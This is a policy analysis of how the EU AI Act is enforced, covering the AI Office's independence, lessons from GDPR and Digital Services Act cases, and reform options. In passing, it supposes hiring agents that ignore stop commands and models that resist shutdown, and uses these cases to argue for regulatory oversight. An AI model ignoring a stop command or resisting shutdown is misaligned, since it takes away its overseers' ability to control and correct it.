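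The final agreement dropped both additions to the article, although the Supervisor keeps its role under Article 74(9). For hiring, the loss of the coordination duty matters more. An AI developer's assistant processes applicants' personal data, so the AI Office and a data protection authority could both examine whether recruiters really make the decisions. Where appropriate, the AI Office must consult authorities involved in applying the AI Act, but a data protection authority may not be one of them.

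*Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the consumer group BEUC, warned that the proposal was moving towards deregulation and called for a clearer governance and enforcement framework. The think tanks that asked for a larger AI Office have a different priority, but the two demands are compatible. A rejected applicant needs to know where to complain, and the authority that receives the complaint needs enough staff to handle it.

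### Is the AI Office independent enough?

Governments had already asked the Commission in December 2025 whether the AI Office would be independent enough for market surveillance. The Commission replied that the Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so the independence requirements for those authorities do not apply to it. The Commission added that it already enforces competition law and other digital laws, and that the AI Office did not need to become an agency.

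In February, Austria proposed that the AI Office meet the same requirements as national authorities under Article 70, including independence, impartiality and adequate resources. Austria had the better argument, because the Commission's reply explains why existing law does not impose these requirements on the AI Office, but not why an authority with the same powers needs fewer safeguards.

Competition law also shows why the concern is reasonable. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion, but it had reportedly postponed the fine for several days after its trade commissioner objected. The Commission can therefore act against a powerful American company, but trade policy can affect when it does so. The AI Office could face similar pressure if it wanted to restrict an American developer's model during trade negotiations.

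National authorities also face political pressure. Article 70 requires them to be independent, but governments still decide their budgets, and a country may hesitate to restrict its most successful AI company. An advantage of having several authorities is that they don't all answer to the same government.

Spain identified another conflict, which was that the Commission would both check certain high-risk systems before sale and supervise them afterwards, so it might have to admit that its own check had missed a fault. The final agreement requires the Commission to entrust these checks to notified bodies, the outside organisations that assess products, although they act on its behalf. The conflict hardly affects hiring assistants, because among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment.

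Parliament's version could have made the AI Office's position more difficult by requiring it to promote innovation and competitiveness as well as fundamental rights when enforcing the Act. The final agreement removed that requirement. The Commission still promotes the AI industry, but Article 75 does not require the Commission's enforcers to do so while they investigate a company.

### Lessons from two earlier laws

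Ireland urged lawmakers not to centralise further until they knew whether the Digital Services Act's division of work had succeeded. That law and the GDPR divide enforcement differently, and both have produced enough cases for a rough comparison.

| Law | Case | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Meta's personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram | Complaints in May 2018 | €390 million in fines, December 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
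| GDPR | WhatsApp's information for users | Inquiry in December 2018 | €225 million fine, September 2021 | 2 years 9 months |
| GDPR | TikTok's data transfers to China | Inquiry in September 2021 | €530 million fine, May 2025 | About 3 years 8 months |
| Digital Services Act | X's verification, advertising and data access | Proceedings in December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Almost 2 years |
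| Digital Services Act | AliExpress's handling of illegal products | Proceedings in March 2024 | Binding commitments on several issues, June 2025 | 15 months |
| Digital Services Act | TikTok Lite's rewards programme | Proceedings in April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |

The Commission's cases in the table were faster, but this does not prove that central enforcement is quicker. The table shows prominent cases rather than averages, and two of the Commission's cases ended with commitments, which usually take less time than a contested fine.

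#### The GDPR's lead authority

Under the GDPR, the data protection authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If any of them object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

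Ireland leads many of the largest cases because companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok have their EU headquarters there. By the end of 2023, the Board had settled nine disputes over draft decisions, eight of them over Irish drafts. In the Meta advertising case, the Irish authority had accepted the company's legal basis for using personal data, but the Board overruled the authority. This corrected what the other authorities considered a serious mistake, but the final decisions came more than a year after the Irish drafts.

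Disagreements explain only part of the delay. In the TikTok case, no authority objected to the draft that Ireland sent the others in February 2025, but the Irish investigation had already taken more than three years. A more powerful central board would have done little to shorten it, though more investigators or a deadline might have helped.

The EU has now set deadlines for cross-border GDPR cases in Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which applies from April 2027. The lead authority normally has 15 months to produce a draft decision and can extend this by up to 12 months for complex cases. Simpler cases have a 12-month limit. The AI Act sets deadlines for correcting a risky system and for answering another authority, but no general deadline for the AI Office to finish an investigation. The GDPR reform suggests that the Act should include one.

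The GDPR's history is a reason to have the AI Office enforce the loss-of-control duties. Many leading model developers are American and have their European offices in a few countries. A lead-authority system could have given Ireland most of the important cases, as it did under the GDPR, and a relatively small country would then have had to build expertise in testing the world's most advanced models.

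The GDPR comparison is less useful for human oversight. A GDPR decision can make a company change how it handles data throughout the EU. An order against the maker of a hiring assistant can improve the product everywhere, but it cannot make a Portuguese supermarket give its recruiters more time to review scores. The AI Act also has no lead authority for a start-up's system. This avoids the Irish bottleneck, but several authorities may investigate the same product.

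#### The Digital Services Act's central supervisor

Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission alone enforces the systemic risk duties of very large platforms and search engines. It shares enforcement of their other duties with national authorities, which also supervise smaller services. In each member state, one authority, the digital services coordinator, organises the national work.

The Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. By then it had also opened cases against Meta, TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and several pornography sites. This is a respectable record for a new law, but it shows that central enforcement is not always fast. Leading developers can replace their models several times in two years, so a similarly long investigation into loss of control might end after the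 model in question had left the market.

National enforcement had its own delays. Member states had to appoint their coordinators by February 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the Court of Justice because they had not appointed one or had not given it the necessary powers. The Commission could still supervise the largest platforms, but people in those countries lacked a fully functioning authority for smaller services. The late national preparations for the AI Act could create the same imbalance.

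The US reaction to the fine on X is also relevant to the AI Office's independence. American officials condemned the fine, and later in December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. The Commission had imposed the fine despite political pressure, but officials who decide on an AI model will know that their decision may have consequences beyond the case.

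There are two reasons not to copy the Digital Services Act for AI control. First, researchers and users can observe much of what a platform does, whereas the best evidence of whether a model resists shutdown may be in the developer's internal test records. Second, a platform usually runs its own service, while an AI product may combine one company's model, another's software and a third's working practices. If the product's stop button fails, regulators would have to work out which company caused the failure, a problem they have not faced under the Digital Services Act.

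### Reforms between the two extremes

#### A central pool of incident and evaluation data

National authorities must already tell the Commission about serious incidents with high-risk systems, and model developers send the AI Office their evaluation reports. A shared database could link the incidents to the evaluations. Suppose 12 hiring agents in nine countries ignore a stop command. Each authority might see an isolated software fault, but a database that recorded each agent's model and version would show whether all 12 used the same version of the same model.

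The database would also make national authorities less dependent on the AI Office to choose relevant information for them. Spain proposed a step in this direction, asking that the Office share its outside experts' findings. Czechia asked that all market surveillance authorities, not only the AI Office, be able to order companies to keep data needed for an investigation. Without that power, a database might point to evidence that a company has since deleted.

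Giving everyone full access to the database would be unwise, because evaluation reports can describe how to make a model misbehave. A Danish inspector, for example, could receive the shutdown results for one model without seeing its cybersecurity tests. Even with good access rules, someone would still have to decide who should act and what effective oversight means.

#### Joint teams

National experts can already join AI Office investigations into systems, but national authorities have no equivalent right to request help from the Office's model testers. Giving them that right would help in the case of the hiring agent that ignored its stop command. A Danish inspector could examine how recruiters used the agent while an AI Office specialist tested whether the model had caused the failure.

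Banking offers a precedent. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. The national staff bring knowledge of the bank and its home market, while the ECB makes the main decisions.

Joint AI teams would be harder to run because they might still have to prepare two decisions, one on the model and one on the system. They would also need staff whose employers can spare them. Sweden warned that requests from the AI Office could disrupt its authorities' own work and wanted the right to refuse such requests under clearly defined conditions. A national authority with two AI specialists might reasonably refuse to lend one for six months.

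#### Binding AI Board opinions

A binding opinion could settle whether Article 14 requires a hiring agent to hold back its queued emails when someone presses stop. Authorities would not have to wait years for the Court of Justice to rule, and the software firm could use one design throughout the EU.

Governments have so far obtained something weaker. Austria and France wanted the Commission to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when writing guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after sale. The final agreement includes this, but the Commission can still depart from the opinion if it explains why.

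The GDPR's Board is an imperfect model for giving the AI Board binding votes. It consists mainly of independent data protection authorities, whereas governments choose their representatives on the AI Board, so binding votes could bring national industrial policy into individual cases. The GDPR's Board also binds only national authorities, not the Commission. Letting the AI Board overrule the AI Office on models would conflict with the Commission's exclusive role under Article 88 of the AI Act.

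A narrower version would be more workable. The Board could issue binding interpretations of the human oversight duties, which both the AI Office and national authorities enforce, without deciding whether a particular company had broken them. Companies could still challenge the interpretations in court. Binding interpretations would make decisions more consistent, but would not give any authority better evidence or more staff.

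#### An independent EU agency

An agency outside the Commission could employ the specialists who test models, and it could take enforcement decisions without asking commissioners responsible for trade or industry. This would most directly answer Austria's objection. But if the agency took over only the AI Office's current work, a start-up's hiring agent and the model it runs on would still have different supervisors.

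Since *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice has also restricted the transfer of broad discretionary powers to separate bodies such as EU agencies, although in 2014 it allowed an EU financial agency to restrict short selling under precise conditions. Deciding whether the remaining risk of losing control over a model is acceptable takes a lot of judgement, so lawmakers would have to define the criteria more closely or leave the final decision with the Commission. Leaving it with the Commission would bring back part of the independence problem.

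Creating an agency would take years. The Commission proposed the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority in July 2021, and the authority is due to start directly supervising financial companies in 2028. If lawmakers wait for the Commission's 2029 report on whether AI needs an agency and then move at the same speed, the agency would begin supervising companies around 2036.

Austria's proposal to apply Article 70 to the AI Office would be much quicker. Lawmakers could also protect the Office's budget, require the Commission to publish its reasons when it rejects the Office's recommendation to open a case, and bar other departments from intervening in individual investigations. The Office would not be fully independent, because the Commission would still appoint its leadership. But these changes would make political interference harder to carry out and easier to detect, without moving any investigators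 to a new agency.
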